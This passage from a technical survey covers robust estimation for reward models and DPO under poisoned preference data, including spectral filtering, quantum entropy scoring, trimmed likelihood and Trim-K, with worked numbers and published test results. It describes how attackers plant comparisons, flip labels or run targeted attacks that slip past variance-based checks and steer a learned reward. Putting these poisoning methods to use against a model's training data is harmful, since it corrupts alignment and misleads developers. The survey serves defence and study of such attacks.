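This holds even if the planted points don't form a tight cluster. To move the average by δ along v, their average position along v must be δ/ε. The average of their squared positions is at least the square of that average, so they add at least about ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance. So if the variance along v exceeds 1 by at most λ, the planted points have moved the average by at most about √(ελ).

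The developer doesn't know v, but the top eigenvalue of the covariance is the largest variance in any direction. If it is at most 1 + λ, the bound √(ελ) holds in every direction. A standard eigenvalue computation therefore replaces the search through exponentially many directions, and a small top eigenvalue certifies that the average is close to the true mean.

An attacker who can also delete genuine points can do a little more damage. Suppose they pick a direction, take the 1,000 genuine points with the largest positive coordinates along it, and replace each with its mirror image on the other side of the mean. The squared coordinates stay the same, so the variance does not rise, but the average moves by about 0.053. No method that relies only on variance can catch this, so the certificate needs a second term, which depends on how much of the genuine data lies in its tails.

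### The filter

If the top eigenvalue exceeds the stopping threshold R, the largest value the developer accepts as normal, the filter deletes points that are extreme along the top eigenvector and checks again. The version below uses a random cut-off to decide which points to delete.

```
input: points z_1 ... z_n, corruption bound ε, threshold R
S = all n points
repeat:
    m = average of S
    C = covariance of S
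    λ, v = top eigenvalue and eigenvector of C
    if λ ≤ R: return m and S
    score_i = (v · (z_i − m))² for each i in S
    set all but the ε|S| largest scores to 0
    T = random number between 0 and the largest score
    delete from S every point with score_i ≥ T
```

When the cluster is at distance 64, the top eigenvector v points towards it. The average has moved 0.64 in that direction, so each planted point scores about (64 − 0.64)² ≈ 4,000. The most extreme genuine points along v score about 25. The first round therefore deletes all 1,000 planted points and no genuine ones, unless the random number falls below 25, which happens less than 1% of the time.

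Under subtler attacks, the filter also deletes some genuine data. It is only guaranteed to delete at least as many planted points as genuine ones on average. Genuine points contribute a variance of about 1 along any direction, so the excess variance must come mostly from planted points. When the top eigenvalue is clearly too high, planted points account for at least half the total score among the highest-scoring points. Under the random cut-off, a point's chance of deletion is proportional to its score, so at least half of the expected deletions are planted points. The survey proves that, with probability at least 2/3, the filter keeps at least a 1 − 6ε share of the genuine sample. With ε = 1%, the developer would then lose at most 6% of it, including the points that the attacker removed.

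In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) choose which points to delete in another way, by comparing the projections onto v with the tails of a Gaussian. They look for a distance beyond which there are far more points than a Gaussian would produce, and delete every point beyond it. They measure distance from the median of the projections because the planted points may have moved the average. Their first implementation deleted no outliers in many realistic cases because the constants from the theory were too cautious, so they adjusted the tail test until each pass deleted between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the data. This works well when the data are corrupted, but it makes the filter delete about that many points whenever the top eigenvalue exceeds the threshold, even on clean data if the threshold is too low.

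### What genuine data must satisfy

The proofs require genuine data to keep roughly the same mean and variance after the removal of any small part of them. Theorists call this property stability. A set S of genuine points with mean μ is (ε, δ)-stable if, for every unit vector v and every subset S′ that contains at least a 1 − ε share of S,

|average over S′ of v·(x − μ)| ≤ δ, and

|average over S′ of (v·(x − μ))² − 1| ≤ δ²/ε.

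The first condition limits how far an attacker can move the mean by deleting genuine points. The second limits how much those deletions can reduce the variance, and therefore how much variance planted points can add without raising the total.

When the genuine data are stable and the top eigenvalue of the corrupted data's covariance is at most 1 + λ, the error of the average is at most a constant times δ + √(ελ). The proof splits the data into the remaining genuine points and the planted points. Let g be the distance between the averages of the two groups. The variance along the line between these averages is at least (1 − ε)(1 − δ²/ε) + ε(1 − ε)g². It is also at most 1 + λ, so g is at most of order δ/ε + √(λ/ε). The planted points move the overall average by εg, which is at most of order δ + √(ελ), and the deletion of genuine points adds at most δ to the error.

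The error of the filter therefore depends on δ, which depends on the tails of the genuine data.

| Genuine data | Error from corruption | Number of points needed, in order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, known covariance | ε√log(1/ε) | d/ε² |
| Known covariance, bounded k-th moments | ε^(1−1/k) | d/ε^(2−2/k) |
| Variance at most 1, nothing else known | √ε | d/ε |

All three error bounds omit constant factors, but none grows with d. For ε = 1%, the first is about 0.02 and the last is 0.1, compared with 0.64 for the plain average under attack. The √ε rate is the best possible for data with bounded variance. If 1% of genuine points lie 10 units out along some direction, which is consistent with a variance of about 1, an attacker can delete exactly those points and move the mean by 0.1 without leaving any trace in the remaining data. Rare features in a sparse autoencoder behave in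 much the same way.

For Gaussian data, Tukey's median achieves an error of order ε, slightly better than the filter. The survey cites evidence that fast algorithms cannot close this gap. When the attacker can both add and delete points, a broad class of algorithms called statistical query algorithms needs more than polynomial time to improve on ε√log(1/ε). The second 2016 method, by Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala, has an extra factor of √log d in its error. It averages the data in the half of the directions with the least variance, then repeats on the other half.

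When the tails are heavy, *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* recommends dividing the points into random groups, averaging each group and filtering the averages. The averages have lighter tails than single points, so the error bound fails far less often. But the groups have to be small, because one corrupted point can corrupt its group's average. With 1% corruption and groups of ten, up to 10% of the averages may be corrupted.

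*Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) adapts the same two conditions to the sparse problems described earlier.

### Scoring every direction at once

An attacker can slow the filter down by planting groups of points in many different directions. Each round uses only the top eigenvector, so the filter may have to remove the groups one at a time. In the worst case this takes about d rounds, each with its own eigenvalue computation.

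Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, score each point against all suspicious directions together. Let C be the covariance, m the average and α ≥ 0 a setting. They compute

U = exp(αC) / trace(exp(αC)), and score_i = (x_i − m)ᵀU(x_i − m).

The matrix exponential has the same eigenvectors as C, but each eigenvalue λ becomes e^(αλ). The score is therefore a weighted sum of squared projections onto all the eigenvectors, with larger weights for those with larger variance. If α = 0, all weights are equal and the score is the squared distance from the average, divided by d. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection onto the top eigenvector. The name comes from quantum entropy, a quantity from physics that measures how evenly the weights spread over directions. U is the matrix that gives the best trade-off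 between variance and this entropy.

An attacker could split the 1,000 planted points into ten groups of 100, each 64 units out along its own perpendicular direction. The average would then move by 0.064 in each of the ten directions, or 0.20 in total, and the variance in each would rise to about 5.1. The planted points have the same length as genuine ones, so a score based on length alone can't separate them. The top eigenvector may point toward only one group or a mixture of several. Dong and colleagues recommend dividing C by its top eigenvalue and setting α = 4. The ten attacked directions then have weights of e⁴ ≈ 55, and the rest have weights of about 2.2. Each planted point scores more than 20 times as high as a typical genuine point, so one round can remove all ten groups.

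In theory, the entropy version needs only about (log d)² rounds, and its total running time is nearly proportional to nd, the size of the data. Its error from corruption matches the ordinary filter's rates, and its sampling error is of order √(d/n). Like the ordinary filter, it needs whitened data. In their image experiment, Dong and colleagues whitened the data with the covariance of about 5,000 fresh, clean images. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found that entropy scoring often detected no outliers in language-model activations that had not been whitened this way.

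### When to stop

The filter stops when the top eigenvalue is at most a threshold R, so R determines whether it deletes any points. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) allows the eigenvalue to exceed 1 by a constant times ε log(1/ε), which is about the variance contributed by the tails of a Gaussian. Later code set the constant to 3, which gives R = 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), so R is the 1.14 mentioned earlier when ε = 1%.

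That threshold is right when n is so much larger than d that the measured variance of clean data is almost exactly 1 in every direction. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues tested their filter in this regime, with 1,000 points per dimension. With 100,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, there are only about 24 per dimension. The measured variance of clean data along any fixed direction is still very close to 1, but the top eigenvalue is the maximum over all directions, and some of them have large variance by chance. For clean Gaussian data, the top eigenvalue is about (1 + √(d/n))². Here √(d/n) = 0.202, which gives about 1.45.

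The usual threshold therefore flags clean data as corrupted, and deleting a few points does not help. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a formula for the eigenvalues of large random covariance matrices, predicts that about 28% of the eigenvalues exceed 1.14, which corresponds to more than 1,000 directions. The filter would have to cut the tails in each of these directions, and every deletion leaves a smaller sample whose measured variances scatter even more. In tests by Anderson and Phillips with no more points than dimensions, the unmodified filter did far worse than the plain average.

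Anderson and Phillips correct the threshold to

R = (1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²,

with t = 10. On clean Gaussian data, the top eigenvalue exceeds this with probability at most 3e^(−t²/8), or about 1 in 90,000. In the example, R comes to 1.52. They change nothing else in the filter, and they make the same correction to entropy scoring, whose published code used the old threshold.

The higher threshold lets planted points add up to 0.52 to the variance along an ordinary direction, which can move the average by up to √(0.01 × 0.52) = 0.07. An attacker who has read the data can choose the direction where the genuine points vary least. The smallest variance in a clean sample is about (1 − 0.202)² = 0.64, so the shift there can reach 0.09. Both shifts are less than half the total sampling error of 0.20, but many times the sampling error along the attacked direction.

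A second correction is necessary if the developer estimated the whitening matrix, because the formula above assumes that genuine data have variance exactly 1 in every direction after whitening. A covariance estimated from m trusted pairs has errors, and whitening with it increases the spread of the eigenvalues. For clean Gaussian data, random matrix theory gives a top eigenvalue of ((1 + h)/(1 − d/m))², where h² = d/n + d/m − d²/(nm).

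| Quantity, for d = 4,096 and n = 100,000 | Top eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Usual threshold for ε = 1% | 1.14 |
| Clean data, exact whitening | 1.45 |
| Clean data, whitening from 1,000,000 trusted pairs | 1.48 |
| Corrected threshold with t = 10 | 1.52 |
| Clean data, whitening from 100,000 trusted pairs | 1.79 |

If there are only as many trusted pairs as comparisons, even the corrected threshold is too low, and the filter will again delete genuine data. The developer can collect about a million trusted pairs or raise R to match the formula. Heavy tails in real embeddings push the top eigenvalue higher still, so measuring it on a second set of n clean pairs, whitened in the same way, is safer than relying on the Gaussian formula.

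### What to filter

The simplest method is to filter the difference vectors x and fit the reward on the remaining comparisons. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020) does this for ordinary regression, where the covariates are the model's inputs. The method handles planted vectors well, because a comparison that is extreme along some direction strongly influences θ in that direction, and the filter deletes such comparisons if there are enough of them to raise the variance.

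But filtering difference vectors cannot detect false labels, including those from the label-flipping attacks on reward models described earlier. The filter uses only the products xxᵀ, which do not depend on the labels, so it deletes the same comparisons no matter how many labels an attacker flips.

Multiplying each x by its label o does bring the labels in. The signed vector o·x is the winner's features minus the loser's. A flip turns o·x into −o·x, which moves the average of the signed vectors but leaves the products xxᵀ the same. The covariance of the signed vectors differs from the second-moment matrix of x only by the square of their average, which is a small change. Flips can therefore move the average without raising any variance. The earlier example of mirror images, where 1,000 points change sides, is this attack.

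The remaining protection is that genuine data contain few comparisons with large components along a given direction v, and the attacker has to flip these to move the signed average along v. With Gaussian data and 1% flips, the shift is at most about 0.053. If the developer knows only that the variance along v is at most R, the bound is 2√(εR), which is 0.2 when R = 1. A filter on x therefore helps against flips indirectly, by removing planted vectors long enough to make a single label very influential.

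Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise*, use this combination to estimate the average of f(x)x, where f is an unknown function with values between −1 and 1. They observe that invented data points can do a lot of harm whatever their labels, but that false labels alone do little harm if the data have thin tails. Their method filters on the second moments of x and then takes the ordinary average of the remaining labelled vectors. For Gaussian x, the error is of order ε√log(1/ε), even if the attacker replaces whole examples.

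A third choice is to filter the gradients of the loss, which depend on both x and o, as Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019) do in *Sever*.

### The signed mean as a reward estimate

The average of the signed vectors is already an estimate of the reward. For a given x, the label is +1 with probability σ(θ·x) and −1 otherwise, so its average is σ(θ·x) − σ(−θ·x) = tanh(θ·x/2). Averaging over x as well gives

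E[o·x] = E[tanh(θ·x/2) x].

Suppose x is Gaussian and whitened. Let u be the unit vector along θ, and write x as g·u + w, where g is the component along u and w is the rest. The label depends only on g. In a whitened Gaussian, w is independent of g and averages zero, so it drops out of the expectation, leaving

E[o·x] = E[g tanh(‖θ‖g/2)] u.

The signed mean points exactly along θ. Undoing the whitening gives E[o·x] = cΣθ in the original features, where c is a positive number that depends only on the typical size of the logits. c is about 0.41 if the logits have a standard deviation of 1.

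The theory of learning halfspaces, which are yes-or-no rules of the form "is w·x above a cut-off?", relies on the same fact. In that field, the vector E[o·x] is called the Chow parameters. *Efficient Testable Learning of General Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2024) explains that for Gaussian x this vector is a multiple of w for any halfspace, and that estimating it is the only known way to get a good enough starting point for general halfspaces. If only labels are false, the estimate requires little of x. *Efficient Testable Learning of Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2023) needs only a variance of at most 2 in every direction.

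A developer can use this to build a simple robust reward model by whitening the difference vectors with a trusted covariance, filtering them with the corrected threshold, and averaging the signed vectors that remain. Multiplying the average by Σ^(−1/2) gives a vector proportional to θ in the original features. Its direction is enough to rank responses, but calibrated probabilities also require the length of θ, which the developer can estimate with a logistic regression that fits a single multiplier. The length of the average is unreliable because sampling error makes it too long.

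In the running example, with logits of standard deviation 1, the whitened signed mean has length 0.41. The attacks compare with it as follows:

| Source of error | Shift of the signed mean | As a share of its length |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error, no attack | 0.20 | 49% |
| 1% of labels flipped | up to 0.053 | 13% |
| 1% planted at distance 64, no filter | 0.64 | 155% |
| 1% planted, filter with R = 1.52 | up to 0.09 | 23% |

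Without a filter, the planted points affect the estimate of θ more than all the genuine comparisons do. Filtering reduces their effect enough that sampling error becomes the largest problem. By the standard large-sample formula, logistic regression would have a sampling error of about 45% on the same clean data, so the signed mean is simpler and only slightly less accurate. The errors from the flips and planted points still matter more than their size suggests, because they all point in the direction the attacker chose.

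Whitening is essential here because the unwhitened average points along Σθ, which exaggerates the features that vary most. Anderson and colleagues study this unwhitened average as a steering vector, which people add to a model's internal state to bring out some behaviour. A steering vector is the average activation for responses that show the behaviour minus the average for those that don't. With paired responses, this equals the average of the paired differences, and swapping the two responses in a pair is the same as flipping a label.

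The main weakness of the signed mean is its assumption about x. The derivation doesn't need x to be exactly Gaussian. It also works if a random scale factor multiplies each whole vector, as Ahnouch and Elaachak found in image embeddings, because w still averages zero for every value of g. But the signed mean gives the wrong weights when some features are rare. Suppose two independent features have variance 1, where the first is always +1 or −1, and the second is +10 or −10 in one comparison in 100 and zero otherwise. If θ = (1, 1), annotators care equally about both features, but the signed mean is about (0.46, 0.10). It gives the second feature less than a quarter of the weight of the first, and its direction is off by 33 degrees. More clean data does not correct this, because the error is in the formula. Logistic regression gets the weights right for any distribution of x that covers both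 features, as long as the labels follow the model. For real embeddings, the signed mean works better as a starting point or a rough check than as a final reward.

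## Fitting the reward when only labels may be false

When the labels are genuine, logistic regression gets the weights right for far more kinds of features than the signed mean does. Label corruption makes some labels false but leaves the difference vectors genuine, and a short calculation shows that in this case the error of even ordinary logistic regression does not grow with the dimension.

### How a flip changes the loss

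Flipping a comparison's genuine label o changes its gradient by o·x, whatever the value of θ. This is because the loss is log(1 + e^−z) for a label of +1 and log(1 + e^z) for a label of −1, where z = θ·x, and these differ by z, which is linear in θ.

Together, the flips add one constant vector to the average gradient,

b = (1/n) Σ oᵢxᵢ, summed over the flipped comparisons.

False labels add only a linear term, with coefficient vector b, to the loss. A linear term has no second derivative, so the curvature of the loss does not change. The damage therefore depends only on how long the attacker can make b and on the curvature, which the attacker cannot change.

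### How far the flips can push the fit

The bound below is derived here from known lemmas. Suppose the features are whitened and sub-Gaussian, and let v be any unit vector. As with the signed mean, an attacker shifts the gradient most along v by flipping the labels of the comparisons with the largest |v·x|. The shift is at most ε times the average |v·x| over those comparisons. With Gaussian features, the most extreme 1% lie beyond 2.58 standard deviations and average 2.89, so the shift is at most 0.029. For sub-Gaussian features in general, the most extreme ε-fraction averages at most a constant times √log(1/ε), so the shift is at most of order ε√log(1/ε). Each difference vector has length about √d = 64, but only a small part of that length can lie along v.

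The attacker can read the data before choosing v, so the bound has to hold in every direction at once. *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (Awasthi, Kong and colleagues, 2022) uses a lemma for another estimator that gives such a bound. If n is at least of order d/ε², then with high probability the average of every set of εn genuine points has length at most a constant times √log(1/ε). Applying the lemma separately to the points on each side of zero along v handles the signs.

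With fewer comparisons there is an extra term, √(εd/n). For Gaussian features and ε = 1%, Chevet's inequality for random matrices shows that the expected length of b is at most about 0.029 + √(εd/n). In the running example (d = 4,096, n = 100,000), this bound is 0.049.

The values of θ fitted to genuine and to flipped labels are at most ‖b‖/m apart, where m is the smallest curvature. If logits have a standard deviation of 1, the curvature is about 0.21 in every direction perpendicular to θ, which gives these rough figures.

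| Source of error | Length of the gradient shift | Movement of θ, as a share of its length |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error, no flips | 0.09 | 45% |
| 1% of labels flipped at random | 0.02 | 10% |
| 1% flipped, furthest out along one direction | 0.03 | 16% |
| Any 1% flipped, upper bound | 0.05 | 24% |
| Any 1% flipped, if all the vectors could line up | 0.64 | 310% |

The last row shows the ε√d error. An attacker who writes the responses can cause this error by planting vectors that all point the same way, while one who only flips labels has to use the vectors already in the data.

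The closest published result concerns linear regression, where labels are real numbers. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that, when the inputs are genuine and Gaussian, simple estimators that limit each data point's influence reach an error of order √(d/n) + ε, up to logarithmic factors. Least squares does not limit this influence, but logistic regression does so automatically, because the gradient from each data point is never longer than its input x.

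### Where the bound can fail

The curvature condition is the most fragile. Curvature shrinks as the logits grow. If their standard deviation rises from 1 to 5, it falls to about 0.08 perpendicular to θ and 0.008 along it. It approaches zero as θ grows, so the argument works only while θ stays bounded. Because the loss is convex, the flipped fit must lie within distance r of the genuine fit if ‖b‖ is smaller than r times the smallest curvature within that distance. Awasthi and colleagues cap the length of θ at a constant R. Yang and colleagues, in their paper on defending DPO, assume that training stays in a ball around its starting point. They also give an example without curvature in which the error of gradient descent grows in proportion to the number of steps.

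Having too few comparisons per feature causes the same problem, because the unpenalised loss has no minimum when the model can fit every label perfectly.

The variance bound on flips in the signed mean also applies here, so the length of b is at most √(ελ) for any features, even heavy-tailed ones, where λ is the top eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ over the sample. For ε = 1% and λ = 1.45, as in the running example, the bound is 0.12, which is larger than 0.049 but much smaller than 0.64.

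Because the xᵢ are genuine, a developer can also bound how far false labels can shift the gradient along any direction v. They sort the values |v·xᵢ|, add up the largest εn and divide by n. To bound the change in the logit of a chosen comparison x₀, they replace v with H⁻¹x₀, where H is the matrix of second derivatives at the fit. This second bound is accurate only to first order, but no attack with εn flips can do much worse while the shift in the fit is small.

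The 24% in the table bounds the typical error in a logit, but an attacker may care about a single response, where the plain fit can be much further off. In the running example, suppose the attacker flips the 1,000 comparisons that lie furthest out along x₀. This moves θ by about 0.13 in that direction. Since x₀ has length about 64, its logit changes by about 8, while a typical logit is 1. Flipping only 0.3% of the comparisons still changes it by nearly 3. This may be part of why Wu and colleagues could promote one chosen response by flipping 0.3% of the labels, though they attacked a fine-tuned network rather than a linear reward.

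### Trimmed maximum likelihood

Trimming tries to do better by leaving out the comparisons that the model explains worst. Finding the best θ and the best subset together is not a convex problem, so the usual procedure alternates between them. For preference labels, the version that Awasthi and colleagues analyse comes down to this:

```
input: comparisons (x_i, o_i), share ε, cap R, tolerance η
θ = 0
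repeat:
    loss_i = log(1 + exp(−o_i θ·x_i)) for every comparison
    S = the (1 − ε)n comparisons with the smallest loss
    θ_new = the θ with length ≤ R that minimises the loss over S
    if this lowers (loss over S) / n by no more than η: return θ
    θ = θ_new
```

Their general algorithm first discards the labels of largest magnitude. That step is for data such as counts and has no purpose when every label is +1 or −1. The fit starts at θ = 0, where every comparison has the same loss, so the first subset is arbitrary and the first refit is close to the plain logistic fit. Trimming by loss starts in the second round.

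Neither choosing the best subset for the current θ nor refitting can raise the loss. The loss starts at no more than log 2 ≈ 0.69 per comparison and falls by more than η each round, so the procedure stops after at most 0.69/η rounds. The theorem uses η = ε², which allows about 7,000 rounds when ε = 1%.

It may stop at a point that is not the best overall, but the proof only needs an approximate stationary point. This is a θ at which the loss over its own best subset has almost no slope in the direction of the true θ*. Suppose the slope were Δ. The second derivative of the logistic loss on whitened features is at most about 1/4, so a small step towards θ* would lower the loss by about Δ². The procedure stopped because no refit could lower it by more than ε², so Δ is at most about ε. (There is a small correction if θ is already very close to θ*.)

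A small slope at θ is enough to bound e, the distance from θ to θ*. The genuine comparisons in the subset contribute a slope towards θ* of at least a constant times e, minus an error of order ε log(1/ε) because the procedure may have removed an unfavourable ε-fraction of them. The false comparisons still in the subset can contribute a slope in the opposite direction, equal to a sum of residuals (the gap between each label and the model's prediction) multiplied by vectors x. Because these vectors are genuine, this sum is at most of order ε√log(1/ε) when the residuals are at most 1. The two contributions nearly cancel at an approximate stationary point, so e is at most of order ε log(1/ε).

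When labels have no upper limit, trimming is essential for limiting the residuals. Any false comparison in the subset must have a loss no larger than those of the genuine comparisons left out, or the procedure would have swapped them. The residuals of false comparisons can therefore be no larger than those of the more extreme genuine ones. With preference labels, the residual never exceeds 1, even without trimming.

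Awasthi and colleagues prove a rate for binomial data, where each label counts how many of m votes went to response A. With high probability, the error is of order

ε √(log(m/ε) log(1/ε) / m),

given at least about d/ε² comparisons. They assume whitened features for simplicity. The procedure itself needs no whitening, because the loss depends only on θ·x, and for other covariances they bound the covariance-weighted distance. No method can get below order ε, so the rate is close to the best possible.

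### What trimming adds

When each pair has one vote (m = 1), the error bound for trimming is ε log(1/ε), or 0.046 for ε = 1%, ignoring constants. The bound derived for the plain fit is ε√(log(1/ε)), or 0.021. These are upper bounds with unknown constants, so we can't tell from them which method is better, but nothing in the theory favours trimming in this case.

The comparison changes when m annotators vote on each pair and the attacker controls every vote on some pairs. A larger m doesn't help the plain fit, because a false count can still be as wrong as 0 out of m. It does help trimming, because genuine counts vary less relative to m and false counts stand out more. Ignoring constants again, trimming has the better rate once m reaches about 7 when ε = 1%.

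Which comparisons trimming removes depends on where the flips are. In the Gaussian example with logits of standard deviation 1, if the current θ is correct, trimming 1% removes comparisons whose observed label had a probability below about 15%. Suppose the attacker flipped the 1% furthest out along θ, to weaken the reward. Trimming catches nearly all of these flips, because their labels contradict confident predictions. It catches only about 8% if the attacker instead flipped the 1% furthest out along a direction perpendicular to θ, because those comparisons have ordinary logits. The other comparisons it removes in that case have honest labels, where the annotator preferred the less likely response. Trimming therefore does little to stop an attacker who wants to add a new preference rather than weaken an existing one.

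Even on clean data, trimming distorts the fit because it removes genuine upsets. In the same example, trimming 1% makes θ about 13% too long, since it removes evidence that people sometimes disagree with the model. Responses keep their ranking, but the probabilities become overconfident. Overestimating ε is much worse. About 32% of genuine labels go against the model, so trimming 30% leaves only a few upsets, all near-ties. The refitted θ would then be more than twenty times too long unless the cap R limits it.

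Trimming the comparisons with the highest loss spares honest close calls as long as there are enough upsets to remove first, because a comparison with logit 0 has a loss of only 0.69. When labels are nearly deterministic and only a percent or so of them contradict the model, close calls are removed next. This discards useful data, since close calls contribute the most curvature for a given length of feature difference.

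Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every comparison and treat errors as sparse outliers. They add an offset δᵢ to each logit, with a penalty of λ|δᵢ|. The best offset has a simple formula, and substituting it into the loss caps each comparison's gradient at λ times the length of x. A suspicious comparison therefore still has a limited influence on the fit, whereas trimming would remove it.

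### Trimming by length

Trimming by loss uses a θ that the false labels have already influenced. Yang and colleagues avoid this with a score that does not depend on the labels. They study DPO with log-linear policies, where the logit is β times the difference between θ·x and an offset from the reference model, with β fixed. When the reference is also log-linear, as in their main test, this is a logistic regression for θ minus the reference weights, so the results are directly relevant to linear reward models.

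Flipping a comparison's label changes the gradient by a vector of length β‖x‖. Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K use this length as the comparison's score and do not try to identify which labels are false. Trim-K ranks the comparisons by score once before training, deletes the K highest and trains on the rest, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but gives the one at rank r ≤ K a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ). With the settings used, K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the comparison with the longest x gets a weight of 0.09, and the weights rise smoothly to 1 at the cut-off.

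Their worst-case bound on the error in θ is the sum of two terms, divided by the curvature. Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the sorted scores and δ the largest score among the comparisons that Trim-K keeps. Flipped labels among the kept comparisons can shift the average gradient by at most Kδ/(n − K), and deleting genuine data adds a bias of at most (Kδ + s₁ + … + s_K)/n. The bound holds throughout training, as long as θ stays in the bounded region.

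Without any defence, K flips can shift the gradient by at most (s₁ + … + s_K)/n. This is smaller than the second part of the closed-form bound alone, so that bound can never show that trimming helps. The true bias from deletion may be much smaller than its bound, and Yang and colleagues state that the theorem does not rank methods.

Length may also be the wrong score. Whitened vectors in high dimensions have almost the same length, so Trim-K can only distinguish between them on the raw features, where length mostly reflects the high-variance directions. When the difference vectors are genuine, the long ones are also the most informative. In linear regression with genuine inputs, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues get a better rate than √(d/n) + ε by relying on the points with the largest projections rather than deleting them. However, their estimator has to search every direction, and they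 give strong evidence that no fast algorithm can match it. Their result also assumes that points are corrupted at random. If the attacker picks the points, an error of order ε is unavoidable.

### Tests with 30% of the labels flipped

Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit posts. The features were sentence embeddings of length 1 with d = 384. They flipped 48,000 labels (30%) at random, on the longest difference vectors, or with a targeted attack. The attack computes the gradient at a chosen wrong θ, then flips comparisons one by one until their vectors nearly cancel that gradient, so that training settles near that θ. Flipping 30% is far outside the range where the derivation above is useful, because in the running example it could move θ by more than its own length.

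The table shows the KL divergence between each trained policy's choices among 100 candidate responses and those of the policy trained with plain DPO on genuine labels, averaged over 5,000 held-out prompts. Zero means no difference. The divergence does not measure how good the responses are. The penalty is (λ/2) times the squared distance from the reference weights, with λ = 0.001.

| Method | No flips, K = 0 | Random flips | Longest vectors flipped | Targeted attack |
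|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Plain DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Less weight on high losses | ≈0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Correction for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

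Trim-K's largest gain, a drop in divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, comes under an attack that flips exactly the comparisons it deletes. The remaining 0.018 comes from the deletion itself, since Trim-K has the same divergence on clean data with the same K. Under the targeted attack, Trim-K deleted only 42% of the flipped comparisons and did worse than no defence. Most of the improvement there comes from the penalty, which lowers the divergence of plain DPO from 0.289 to 0.130. Adding trimming lowers it only to 0.118. Choosing which comparisons to delete by length helped a little, since deleting the same number at random with the same penalty gave a divergence 0.009 higher.

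These random controls showed that 35,256 of the comparisons had a difference vector of zero, probably because the embedding model cut off its input after 256 tokens and a long prompt left no room for the response. Those comparisons have no influence on θ, so Trim-K removed 30% of all comparisons but about 38% of the ones that affect θ.

The last two rows are relevant to trimming by loss. One method gives less weight to comparisons with a high loss, like a soft version of trimmed maximum likelihood, and its error under the targeted attack was almost four times that of plain DPO. Yang and colleagues suggest that once the model has partly fitted the false labels, correctly labelled comparisons start to look like the hard ones. The effect should be weaker when only a few percent of labels are flipped, but they did not test that case. The correction for random flips used the true flip rate and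 was by far the best method when flips were random. Yang and colleagues also ran two methods designed for shifts in the data distribution. These scored between 0.09 and 0.11 in every column, which made them the best methods under the targeted attack and the worst when there was no attack.

### Smaller attacks and a misjudged K

Real attackers are unlikely to control 30% of the labels, so Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack at 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% on the Stanford Human Preferences, Anthropic HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback datasets. Each run used 6,000 training comparisons, and the results are averages over three random seeds. The divergences here compare only the two responses in each held-out pair, so they are on a different scale from those in the table.

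At 5%, plain DPO had a divergence of 0.010 to 0.015, and every method with the penalty had at least double the divergence of plain DPO. At 10%, the results were mixed. At 20% and 30%, the penalty reduced the divergence on every dataset, for example from 0.110 to 0.043 on Stanford Human Preferences at 30%. Adding Trim-K to the penalty changed the divergence by at most 0.004. Trim-K without the penalty did worse than plain DPO in eleven of the twelve settings and tied in the other. Replacing the linear function with a small nonlinear network gave a similar pattern at 30%. Trim-K alone did worse than plain DPO, and Trim-K with the penalty did better than the penalty alone.

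If the developer sets K = 48,000 on the large dataset when there are no flips, Trim-K reaches 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K 0.007, so an overestimate does some harm, but not much. On the smaller datasets, Yang and colleagues fixed the true share of flips at 20% and varied the assumed share from 0% to 32%. With the penalty, the assumed share made little difference. On Stanford Human Preferences, the divergence fell from 0.039 to 0.036 across the whole range. Without the penalty, a larger K usually gave worse results. They also tried choosing K by comparing each trained policy with the clean one on held-out data, which a real developer could not do. Only 15 of the 36 choices were at or above the true 20%, so even the K chosen this way was a poor estimate of how many labels were false.

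## Fitting the reward when whole comparisons may be false

In the running example (d = 4,096, n = 100,000, ε = 1%, logits with a standard deviation of 1), label flips shift the average gradient by at most about 0.05. An attacker who also writes the responses can supply new difference vectors that all point the same way, which raises the limit to ε√d = 0.64.

### What invented comparisons do to the fit

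The shift shrinks as the model learns to predict the planted labels, because each comparison's gradient is proportional to its residual, and the size of the residual is the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. A constant shift of 0.64 would move θ by about three times θ's length.

The total damage is also limited. At θ = 0 every comparison has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693, so the fitted θ has an average loss of at most 0.693. If 1% of the comparisons are planted, the average loss on the genuine ones is at most 0.693/0.99 = 0.70, even if the planted ones have no loss. The attacker can make the reward useless, but its average loss on genuine comparisons will be at most slightly higher than that of a coin toss. Linear regression has no such limit. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* cites classical results that a single false data point can do unbounded damage even to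 standard robust regressions.

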